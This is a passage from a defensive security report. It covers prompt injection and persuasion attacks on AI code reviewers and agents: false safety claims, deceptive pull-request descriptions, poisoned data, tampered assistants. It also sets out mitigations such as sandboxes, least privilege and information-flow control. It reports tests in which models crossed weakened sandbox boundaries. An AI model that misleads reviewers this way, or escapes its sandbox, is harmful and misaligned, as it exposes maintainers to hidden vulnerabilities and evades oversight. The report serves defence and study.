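A manipulated approval looks like any other, unlike a token in a public comment or a strange command in a log. If someone finds the flaw a year later, it will look as if the AI tool just missed it, which also happens without an attacker.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a reviewer may block a dangerous change without identifying the vulnerability that makes it dangerous. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the reasons six models gave for flagging vulnerable files. For five of the models, most of the reasons were unrelated to the known vulnerability. A contributor could fix the problem the reviewer named and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it.

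### Four routes to the advice

An outsider can influence a tool's advice in four places:

- **The code under review or its description.** The attacker only needs to be able to submit a change.
- **Documentation that the assistant consults.** The attacker needs to control a page or file that the assistant will read.
- **The assistant or the user's account.** The attacker needs a stolen password, for example, or a malicious browser extension on the user's computer.
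- **The model's training data.** The attacker needs to get material into the data that a company uses to train or adjust the model.

The evidence is strongest for the first route.

### Telling a model that the code is safe

Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. They changed only the wording of the request. The table compares a neutral request with one that firmly stated the code did not contain the type of vulnerability in question.

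| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral request | Vulnerable files flagged, reassuring request | Fixed files flagged, neutral request | Fixed files flagged, reassuring request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
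| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The reassurance reduced detection by 7 to 94 percentage points. But with the neutral request, most of the models flagged nearly every file, including the fixed ones, so their high detection rates don't show much skill. Some of the flags on fixed files were correct, because those files had other bugs. The reassurance mainly made the models less willing to flag anything.

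Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, came to a similar conclusion after testing eight models on code in three languages. They compared reassuring and alarming versions of three cues. The average gap between the two versions was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier scan result and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed. An outsider doesn't normally write the reviewer's task, but may be able to fake a reputation or a scan result. In a simulated attack that combined such cues, the models missed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected.

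False assurances that code is safe seem to mislead models more than false alarms do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely reported that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely reported that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, whereas the false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. A test on seven further models confirmed the difference. When told that a check was missing, the models tended to look for it and find it. They were much less likely to question an assurance that the code was safe, which is what an attacker would claim.

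### Attacks through a pull request

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested text that an attacker could supply. They took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects, undid the fixes and submitted the results as pull requests to private copies of the projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of them, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the other 16.

With a plain description, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The researchers traced CodeRabbit's three approvals to a bug in the service. They then ran 264 tests with fixed phrases that vouched for the author or the change. Only one previously rejected change was approved, and CodeRabbit rejected it in all five repeat reviews. In these tests, Claude Code also rejected a change that it had approved with a plain description.

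Descriptions that a language model wrote for each change were far more effective. The reviewers approved 15 of the 33 changes at the first attempt, and 32 after up to ten rounds of revision in response to the reviews. Four of the 33 had passed with a plain description, so the persuasive text changed the verdict on 28 of the other 29. When the researchers removed the descriptions, commit messages and comments, the reviewers no longer approved any of those 28.

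Each round cost less than $2, and an attacker can practice on a private copy of the project, so the maintainers may see only the final version. But when the researchers repeated the reviews of successful changes, Claude Code approved them only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit only 66%.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found an even stronger effect from comments inside the code in *ALIBI*. They tested four AI vulnerability detectors on 125 programs that could crash because they used a memory address without checking that it was valid. Comments falsely claiming that the code was safe, which another model revised after each failure, reversed 91% to 100% of the detectors' correct verdicts. In one detector, several agents debated each suspected flaw, and the comments still reversed all of its correct verdicts. These rates count an attack as successful if any of ten kinds of comment worked within five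 rounds of revision. On the first try, a single comment succeeded 15% to 37% of the time, depending on its style. The detectors used small or old models, the most capable of which was GPT-4o.

Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton of 100 code samples, which found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models. This need not contradict the other results. The fixed phrases in Alexopoulos and colleagues' test failed, which suggests that generic reassurance has little effect on a good reviewer, while a false explanation written for the particular code can have a large effect. The models and tasks also differ too much to combine the results into one overall figure.

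### How much the model matters

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on 1,062 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, presenting the same code changes with up to 15 kinds of deceptive description. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most of the pull requests under all the main kinds of description. Some of the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% when the description claimed that someone had already approved the change or that another program required it.

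The agents could not check such claims from the code. They did better when the description clearly contradicted the change, for instance by listing tests that weren't there. Even GLM-5 was inconsistent. Of the changes it accepted when the description claimed earlier approval, it rejected more than 80% when the same code came with a different description.

The benchmark can't show how much harm the deception did, because it included no honest descriptions for comparison. It also probably makes two of the weaker agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, look worse than they are, because the researchers kept only pull requests that at least one of them had approved in an earlier test. The researchers told the agents to review the changes but didn't mention security, so a reviewer told to look for security problems might do better.

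Nakibly and Babo found that real attackers have also tried to forge verdicts. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) examines a related danger, in which an attacker uses a reviewer's repair suggestions to write a change that looks like a fix but keeps the flaw.

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that asking an agent to check third-party code for flaws can expose the user to an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The article reports no response from Anthropic or OpenAI.

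### Documentation and training data

There is less evidence about the other routes. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) found that when an attacker influenced the material a model saw while writing code, the share of vulnerable output rose from 3.5% to 37.4%. Direct instructions to write insecure code succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 17.5% for subtle hints. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. In Unit 42's demonstration, a planted social media post also led an assistant to write a backdoor, but this is only one example.

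Researchers have shown in experiments that poisoned training data can make a model write vulnerable code. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, summarise an earlier study by Oh and colleagues in which many developers accepted code from a poisoned model. But the company training the model may remove the poisoned material, and the planted behaviour is hard to change once training ends. Ryu and colleagues cite no real case of someone poisoning a coding assistant this way.

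### A compromised assistant: the EviLLM study

An attacker who controls part of the connection between a developer and the model can distort its security advice without poisoning anything. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues showed in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* that an attacker could make code-completion tools write insecure code significantly more often without access to the model's internals. Ryu and colleagues tested whether people would notice the result of such an attack.

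One method changed the standing instructions in a user's ChatGPT account, which an attacker could do with a stolen password. In June 2025, ChatGPT did not notify users of such a change. The other method used a malicious browser extension. ChatGPT displayed its normal answer, but the copy button gave the user a vulnerable version of the code.

The main results come from 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training. They had to use ChatGPT for two Python tasks. One was to store website comments in a database and display the latest five, and the other was to encrypt and decrypt text. They had no time limit and didn't know about the attack.

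| Attack | Participants | Submitted both planted flaws | Submitted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account instructions | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Malicious browser extension | 13 | 10 | 3 |

Participants submitted 34 of 42 possible flaws, or 81%. The other four participants don't seem to have caught the attack either. The researchers attribute two of the clean results to shortcomings in the attack. One participant typed the code by hand instead of copying it, and one noticed something odd but thought it was text left over from the previous participant.

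The 81% figure may not apply to developers in general. The sample was small, the tasks had no real consequences, and nobody else reviewed the code. The experiments also ran between November 2024 and May 2025, with GPT-4o and a small Llama model. The study describes no control group using an unaltered ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often these people would have submitted similar flaws anyway.

The extension also tests whether participants check code after pasting it, which is slightly different from whether they trust bad advice. The code on the screen could be safe, so participants could notice the flaw only by rereading the code they had pasted. The changed account instructions are a better test of manipulated advice, but only eight people took part in that experiment.

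### Would a human reviewer catch it?

One might object that these attacks matter little if someone reads the code before using it. The vulnerabilities are often visible, and a false comment doesn't change what the program does.

The experiments on AI reviewers don't settle this, because they didn't test human reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that their persuasive descriptions would make people suspicious. That seems plausible, particularly when a description claims that something was approved earlier. A maintainer will often know whether she approved it, while an AI reviewer may have no way to check.

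The EviLLM pilot also offers some support for the objection. The researchers excluded 22 people who had tried an early version of the extension, and classed four of them as having resisted the attack. One recognised the database flaw and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. Two others noticed that the copied code didn't match the code on the screen. So people can catch these attacks, although an ordinary pull request wouldn't show a mismatch between copied and displayed code.

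None of the 17 people who submitted vulnerable code in the main study recognised the attack, even though they had unlimited time. Participants in Serafini and colleagues' experiment also relied on bad advice from an altered ChatGPT. Participants in both experiments were using an assistant to do a task rather than reviewing a stranger's change, so the results don't show how often maintainers would detect an attack.

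Persuasive explanations can mislead human reviewers too. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention a University of Minnesota experiment in which deliberately vulnerable changes partly got past Linux kernel reviewers. Melo and colleagues cite a case in which a reviewer worried that a change might leak sensitive data, but the developer's claim that the design was intentional ended the discussion.

A human reviewer therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't reliably stop it. The protection also depends on the maintainer reading the code herself, because the agent's verdict alone gives her no independent evidence that the change is safe. None of these studies measured whether a false approval from an AI reviewer makes a person check the code less carefully.

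## Defences against planted instructions

A maintainer can't count on noticing planted text, and a model can't reliably identify from the text alone whose instructions to follow, so defences work at different stages of an attack. Some remove text before the model reads it, some make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, and others limit what the agent can do if it follows them anyway. Some newer designs try to keep outside text from influencing the agent's plan at all. Each defence requires the project to give up something, usually a useful feature or somebody's time.

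### Removing text before the model reads it

The simplest filter deletes text that people can't see on the page. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on issues that developers assign to it, has such a filter. According to GitHub's documentation, text inside an HTML comment in an issue never reaches the agent. The filter is an ordinary program, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from their census, deleting HTML comments stopped all eight that had worked. The result was partly built into the test, because the census had looked only for hidden text. The filter does not remove visible planted text.

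Projects also use hidden comments to send messages to their own agents, and Nakibly and Babo warn that removing every comment would disable these messages. They traced 1,243 such messages to 14 tools or projects. Filtering comments only in front of the model may disable fewer of them, because 438 are for conventional programs that work alongside the agents and could still read the thread directly. The other 805 are for a model and would no longer reach it.

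Nakibly and Babo propose filtering by author instead, so that an agent receives hidden text only from the project's members and bots. As a rough guide, this filter would have removed 30 of the 43 attacks in their data, 29 from accounts with no connection to the project and one from an account that no longer exists. The other 13 came from repository owners' accounts. Eleven of those were the promotional issues aimed at visiting developers' agents, so a visitor's agent can't simply trust whoever owns the repository.

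GitHub's account labels wouldn't be enough for such a filter. About a fifth of the projects' messages to their own agents came from people whom GitHub lists only as contributors, although the researchers confirmed that these people lead the projects. Text from a project's templates also appears under a contributor's name. A project would therefore need its own list of trusted accounts and a way to recognise its template text. Nakibly and Babo recommend replacing the hidden comment, for anything that grants permission, with a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

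A stricter filter removes visible text too. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions, commit messages and comments from their deceptive pull requests, the AI reviewers stopped approving changes they had approved with the text present. This is one of the few measures that help against both false claims and planted commands. But honest contributors use the same fields to explain what a change is for, and a reviewer without them may misjudge legitimate work. A project could run each review twice, with and without the description, and have a person check the change whenever the verdicts differ, though this would double the cost of reviewing.

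### Making the model resist

Developers train models on examples in which outside text conflicts with what the user or vendor asked for, and reward the models for following the user or vendor. Marking untrusted text makes it easier for the model to recognise. The harness puts outside text between special delimiters, or repeats a distinctive marker throughout it, and gives the model standing instructions to treat marked text only as data. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines it with a detector called Prompt Shields. A detector is a classifier that looks for signs of an injection, usually in the incoming text, and blocks or flags what it finds.

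In tests, attackers who knew which of these defences a system used, and kept adjusting their text to get past it, defeated many of them. Attacks are also so rare in repositories that most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector may be false.

Still, the best models have become much harder to steer. The main evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a comparison on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from July. It gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

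| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures about its own model and its competitors, although the benchmark comes from the security firm Gray Swan. Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured rate was 2.0%, so repeated attempts help an attacker nearly as much as independent ones would.

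Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

The type of task can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on two kinds of task in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

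The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic treated a 1% success rate, measured in an earlier test with an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk.

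Boris Cherny of Anthropic claims that the success rate of prompt injection attacks falls to about zero when the company combines a resistant model with injection detectors and Auto Mode, Claude Code's form of auto-approval. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him. Combining defences is sensible because one may stop an attack that another misses. But the figure applies to the attacks Anthropic tested, and attackers can try others.

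These scores are weak evidence of how well models resist planted instruction files, which reach the model as the owner's guidance. Resistance is also less useful when a model achieves it by refusing to answer, as two Claude models often did in the replay.

### Limiting what a workflow can reach

A project controls its workflow's permissions directly, whichever model it uses. Nakibly and Babo recommend that an agent that reads issues should have no secrets and no write access it doesn't need. A labelling agent only needs to read issues and add labels, so it doesn't need a token that can change code, edit workflows or merge pull requests. The project should set the token's permissions explicitly and keep cloud credentials out of any job that an outsider can trigger. It should also deny shell access to any agent that doesn't need it.

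The vendors' published examples have not always followed this advice. Of the five GitHub workflows that Isbarov and colleagues attacked, four left the workflow's token in the project folder and two gave the agent unrestricted tools.

Their study, GitInject, also measured what several countermeasures achieve. The researchers used the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and five ordinary review tasks, such as checking a security fix or noticing outdated documentation. They kept each attack on a workflow and model where it had worked, and ran everything five times with each defence:

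| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the token in the project folder | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the downloaded project | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Accept only contributors on a trusted list | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Don't let the agent merge changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
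| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three plus the trusted list | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The token setting (`persist-credentials: false` in GitHub's standard download step) was the only measure that had no drawback. It blocked three thefts, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses this step, whether or not the project uses an AI agent.

Restricting the agent's tools also protected the key for Google's Gemini model, because the attack needed a shell to find it. The restriction had no effect on the four attacks that made a reviewer overlook a flaw. Those attacks succeed when the agent fails to write a warning, and no tool permission can make it write one. Preventing the agent from merging changes didn't stop these attacks either. The agent can't merge the bad code itself, but the maintainer still reads its misleading review.

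Removing Markdown files blocked all six attacks that used an instruction file, but it also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. When it was combined with the token and tool measures, two attacks still worked: a false claim in a pull request's description and the attack that runs up the project's AI bill. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this combination as a baseline for projects that review outsiders' changes automatically. Four of the five ordinary tasks could still be completed with the combination, and also with the tool or Markdown measure alone, so those two measures presumably block the same task.

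The trusted list looks perfect in the table because every attack in the test came from an outsider. It works by refusing automated review to anyone not on it, including the volunteers whose changes most need checking. It also has no effect on a malicious instruction file that the project has already merged. The test was small, with only five ordinary tasks, so each one accounts for a fifth of the usefulness score.

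A less destructive defence is to load instruction files only from the trusted branch, the version of the project that maintainers have already accepted. The agent can still review a contributor's proposed changes to AGENTS.md, but it follows the old version while doing so. GitInject didn't test this exact arrangement. The main difficulty is deciding which files to treat this way. Isbarov and colleagues point out that vendors decide which files their agents obey, and that the range grew during the study from Markdown notes to custom commands and tools in other formats. A workflow with a fixed list of file names may therefore be out of date after the agent's next release. Vendors could solve this better than projects can, by making their harnesses ignore all configuration from unmerged changes.

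### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around a program. The agent can still request any command, but the command fails if it tries to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address. The boundary applies whether the request came from the user, a planted instruction or a mistake by the model.

An agent needs limits on both file access and network connections. If only its file access is limited, it can send out any secret in the folders it is allowed to read. If only its network connections are limited, it could change a settings file outside the project, and an unrestricted program might later act on that file.

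GitHub says it runs Copilot's cloud agent in a temporary environment that it destroys after each session, so a successful injection can't leave anything behind there. A firewall blocks connections to unauthorised addresses by default, though customers can change it or turn it off. Anthropic's Claude Code also restricts file access and network connections, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). In the documentation for its managed agents, Anthropic states that the model's behaviour is not a security control. It advises customers to allow only the network destinations an agent needs and to review the list regularly.

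One of GitInject's attacks stole a workflow's token from OpenAI's Codex despite its sandbox. The sandbox let the agent read the whole project folder, which happened to contain the token, and the workflow then published the agent's answer as a comment. Three simpler attempts had failed because of sandbox and network limits, but this one used only access that the agent was supposed to have.

Allowing an agent to connect to a network destination leaves a similar gap because, according to Exame, the permission applies to the whole destination and not just to the operation the company had in mind. An agent that contacts GitHub to download code may also be able to publish text there, which is where the stolen credentials appeared in the Comment and Control attack. A sandbox also can't stop the developer from later running the agent's code outside it.

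Agents sometimes use gaps in a sandbox even when they are not under attack. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test in which six of its models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Exame reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused resources from outside the sandbox boundary in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. The models tried to cross the boundary less often when they were told the rules explicitly.

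An earlier test had a similar pattern but higher rates, probably because most of its tasks couldn't be solved from inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic weakened the sandboxes on purpose, so these rates don't predict everyday behaviour, but they suggest that a project shouldn't rely on an agent to respect a boundary it can cross.

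### Asking a person first

GitHub can hold a workflow from an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. Without approval, the agent never starts. Isbarov and colleagues note that once approved, the workflow is just as exposed as it would have been without the approval step. The protection therefore depends on how well the maintainer reviews the contribution, including its instruction files and hidden text, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save her.

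Copilot's cloud agent requires human decisions at several points. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that only people with write access can start the agent, and that it can push changes only to its own branches. Someone with write access must allow workflows before they run on those changes. The person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request, so a project that requires approval needs a second person to review it, which would be hard with only one maintainer.

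On a developer's own computer, the agent may instead ask before each command or file change. This can work well if requests are rare and easy to understand. But a long task may involve dozens of requests, nearly all harmless, and people start to approve them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic acknowledges this, according to Exame, but it is hard to say how large the problem is because tests such as AIShellJack's ran with auto-approval switched on.

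Auto-approval reduces the number of approval requests, often with a list of commands the user has accepted in advance. Flaws in the program that enforces the list can let other commands through. Liu and colleagues describe one in versions of Cursor before 2.3 that let a whole class of commands bypass the list, even when it was empty (CVE-2026-22708). A correctly enforced list also has limits, because a command's name often reveals little about its effect. For example, a harmless-sounding command to run the tests executes whatever code the test files contain.

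I think users are better off approving a boundary than a long series of steps. Inside a sandbox, the agent can edit the project and run its tests without asking. It has to ask only when it needs something outside, such as a new network address or permission to publish. Exame describes this as part of the reason for Claude Code's sandbox. The user then sees fewer requests, and each is more likely to deserve her attention. She still needs to understand what each request would allow, and an attacker can try to make a harmful one look like a normal part of the task.

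### Keeping outside text out of the plan

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one, which gives planted text repeated chances to change its course. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a different arrangement, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program containing the tool calls that the task needs.
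2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to make sense of outside text, it sends the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

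Suppose the booking system's maintainer asks an agent to summarise issue 12 and send the summary to the club's committee. The planning model might write something like this:

```python
issue = get_issue(12)                         # a stranger may have written this
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", issue) # inherits the same restrictions
send_message(to="committee", text=summary)    # checked before it runs
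```

Text planted in the issue can't add a fourth line that opens a private repository, because the program was complete before any model read the issue. It can't change the recipient either, because the maintainer supplied it. If she had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever was named in the issue, the recipient would have come from untrusted text, and a sensible policy would require her approval before the interpreter sent it.

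The records in steps 4 and 5 are a form of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. Each value *v* has a set of permitted readers, *R(v)*, and a mark that shows whether it comes only from trusted sources. When a program combines two values *a* and *b* into *c*, then

R(c) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

and *c* counts as trusted only if both *a* and *b* do. The program may send *v* to an audience *A* only if everyone in *A* is also in *R(v)*.

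In Invariant Labs' attack through GitHub's MCP server, an agent copied private information into a public pull request. Under this rule, only people with access to the private repository would have been allowed to read that information. Anyone can read a public pull request, so the system would have blocked the copy. It wouldn't have needed to detect the planted issue or work out the purpose of the model's actions. The same rule would have stopped the GitLost leak.

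The mark for trusted sources is harder to use. Once an ordinary agent reads an issue written by a stranger, that text may influence everything the model writes afterwards, so a strict system has to treat all of the agent's later decisions as untrusted. The system could soon block the agent from doing anything important. Microsoft's FIDES, another system based on information-flow control, reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in variables that the planning model can refer to without reading. PYMNTS describes FIDES's protection as deterministic, meaning that conventional code enforces the rules, so better wording doesn't help an attacker.

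Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulator that GitInject later used for comparison. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a model resists planted instructions. CaMeL also requires someone to write the policies, and the system has to run more than one model.

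The guarantee covers only the actions that the policies forbid. A planted issue could still mislead the second model into producing a false summary, which the committee would receive in a legitimate message. A review agent built this way could still approve a bad change because of a false claim in the change's description.

CaMeL would probably lose more of its usefulness on coding tasks than on AgentDojo's tasks, such as email, travel and banking, where the user's request often determines the steps. A coding agent that fixes a failed test can't plan everything in advance, because the next step depends on the error message, and an agent that builds a stranger's project has to follow its README. Separating the plan from outside text therefore suits routine jobs best, and many of the agents that read issues filed by strangers do such jobs.

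### A triage agent before and after redesign

Suppose the booking project's triage agent only has to choose a label for each new issue, but the maintainer set it up by copying an example that gave it broad access. Anthropic published such an example for sorting issues. According to GitInject's list of settings, it let anyone start the agent, gave the agent unrestricted tools and left the workflow's token in the project folder.

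Labelling needs very little of this. The maintainer can write the plan herself and use the model for a single decision:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | Anyone who opens an issue |
| What the model reads | The raw issue, plus any file or old issue it opens | The visible title and text of the new issue, up to a fixed length |
| Tools | Shell, files and comments | None |
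| GitHub token | Can change code, issues and pull requests | None in the model's job; a separate script has one that can change issues |
| Other secrets | A key for the model and a cloud credential, both within reach of the shell | A key for the model, which no tool can read |
| Link to releases | Shares a file cache with the release workflow | No shared cache |
| Result | Whatever the agent does | One label from a fixed list |

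The new workflow has two jobs with separate permissions. In outline:

```yaml
permissions: {}          # no access unless a job requests it

jobs:
  choose-label:          # calls the model, which has no tools
    permissions: {}
  apply-label:           # conventional script, no model
    needs: choose-label
    permissions:
      issues: write
```

The script in the second job accepts the model's answer only if it exactly matches a label on the list. Otherwise it leaves the issue for a person, so a refusal or a strange answer doesn't make the issue disappear. The script takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the model's answer can't change the label on a different issue. It handles the answer as data and never pastes it into a command. The script's token could edit or close any issue, because GitHub doesn't offer a narrower permission for labels only, but the model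 never runs in the job that holds the token.

The redesign doesn't prevent injection as Wang and colleagues define it, because a stranger's text still influences an answer that a later script acts on. But it greatly limits what a successful injection can do. An attacker could choose any label on the list for their own issue, such as one that makes spam look like an urgent bug. They could also open many issues to run up the bill for the model, so the project needs a spending limit. They couldn't steal a token, read private code or tamper with a release.

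This holds only while the labels are harmless. If a label starts a coding agent or marks an issue as having passed a security check, an attacker can trigger that effect by planting text that gets the label applied. Nakibly and Babo advise never letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate. The maintainer should therefore leave such labels off the list and apply them by hand.

The project also loses some features, because the new agent can't ask for missing details, try to reproduce a bug or search old issues for duplicates. The maintainer could restore the duplicate search by having a conventional search program find similar issues and give their titles to the model. But the model would then read text from several strangers while judging someone else's issue. A planted title could lead it to mark a genuine vulnerability report as a duplicate, and if the workflow closed duplicates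 automatically, the maintainer might never read the report. The model should only suggest duplicates, and a person should decide whether to close them.

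## Checking code and security advice that an AI tool produced

Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't make the code it writes safer, so someone has to check that code before release. A maintainer can ask the agent for secure code, scan the result, test it, have another model review it, or read it herself, and each method catches different mistakes.

### Asking for secure code

The easiest measure is to put security requirements in the prompt, or in an instruction file that applies to every session. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes a guide to writing such instructions for coding assistants.

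In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to prompts for coding agents. The paragraph required parameterised queries, salted password hashes, secure cookies and checks that users could act only on their own records, among other things. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each built 100 small web applications from a plain description, then built them again with the paragraph added. Scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application when the paragraph was included, and the effect was similar for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

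These were scanner findings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Most of the reduction came from general precautions such as security headers and cookie settings. The paragraph may therefore help less in an existing project, where someone has already made those choices.

It also roughly doubled the number of packages each application used directly, from about three to more than six. The agents often treated the requirements as features to build. In the 38 comparisons where the description mentioned no users or accounts, the agent added a login or session package 36 times with the paragraph and 17 times without it. High-severity warnings about known flaws in dependencies rose from 198 to 344, although warnings per dependency did not increase.

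Andročec recommends asking only for protections that the application needs and naming the packages to use. Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came only from newly added packages. Twelve applications used alternatives to these packages and had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. The comparison is suggestive, but it was not a controlled test because the agents chose the packages themselves.

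### Security instructions that break the program

A model that concentrates on security may write code that rejects legitimate input. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe a function that had to store values in a web header. When its prompt described likely weaknesses, a model wrote a version that blocked the characters an attacker would need and passed the security test, but also rejected an ordinary list of preferred languages.

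Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured this effect on 186 feature requests from real projects. Their agent already had a general security reminder. They then made it name the likely weaknesses before it wrote any code, or told it which weakness to avoid. The table compares their results with newer ones from Wu and colleagues and from Al Mamun and Uddin:

| Model | Added guidance | Working code | Working and secure code |
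|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Name likely weaknesses first | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | The actual weakness to avoid | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sentence reminder | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One-sentence reminder | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Secure-code instruction and descriptions of weaknesses | 84.7% → 89.6% | 81.2% → 86.6% |
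| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Explanations with flawed and repaired code examples | 84.7% → 72.8% | 81.2% → 69.6% |

The three models tested in 2026 worked on different tasks from Claude 4 Sonnet, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Depending on the guidance, a 2026 model can still produce less working code. A short reminder reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's working code very little, while the code examples made Claude Sonnet 5.5 worse on both measures.

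Security requirements can leave fewer programs working, and looking only at the working ones hides this. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), security requirements raised the share of working programs that resisted every attempted exploit from 65% to 86%, but the number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. When an agent wrote the code, that number fell slightly in both web frameworks tested.

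### Sending warnings back to the model

A developer can easily run a static scanner on every change and give its warnings to the model to fix. Livshits summarises a study in which Yan and colleagues did this with CodeQL. Models that were good at following instructions benefited significantly when the warnings came with an explanation and a suggested fix, but repairs were inconsistent and sometimes introduced new problems. Livshits also summarises a study in which Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to fix its own bugs, and it often added vulnerabilities to code that had been safe.

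A scanner also can't prompt a repair for a flaw it doesn't detect. In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL failed to find six types of weakness, including missing authentication and incorrect permissions. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the code controls access to data correctly.

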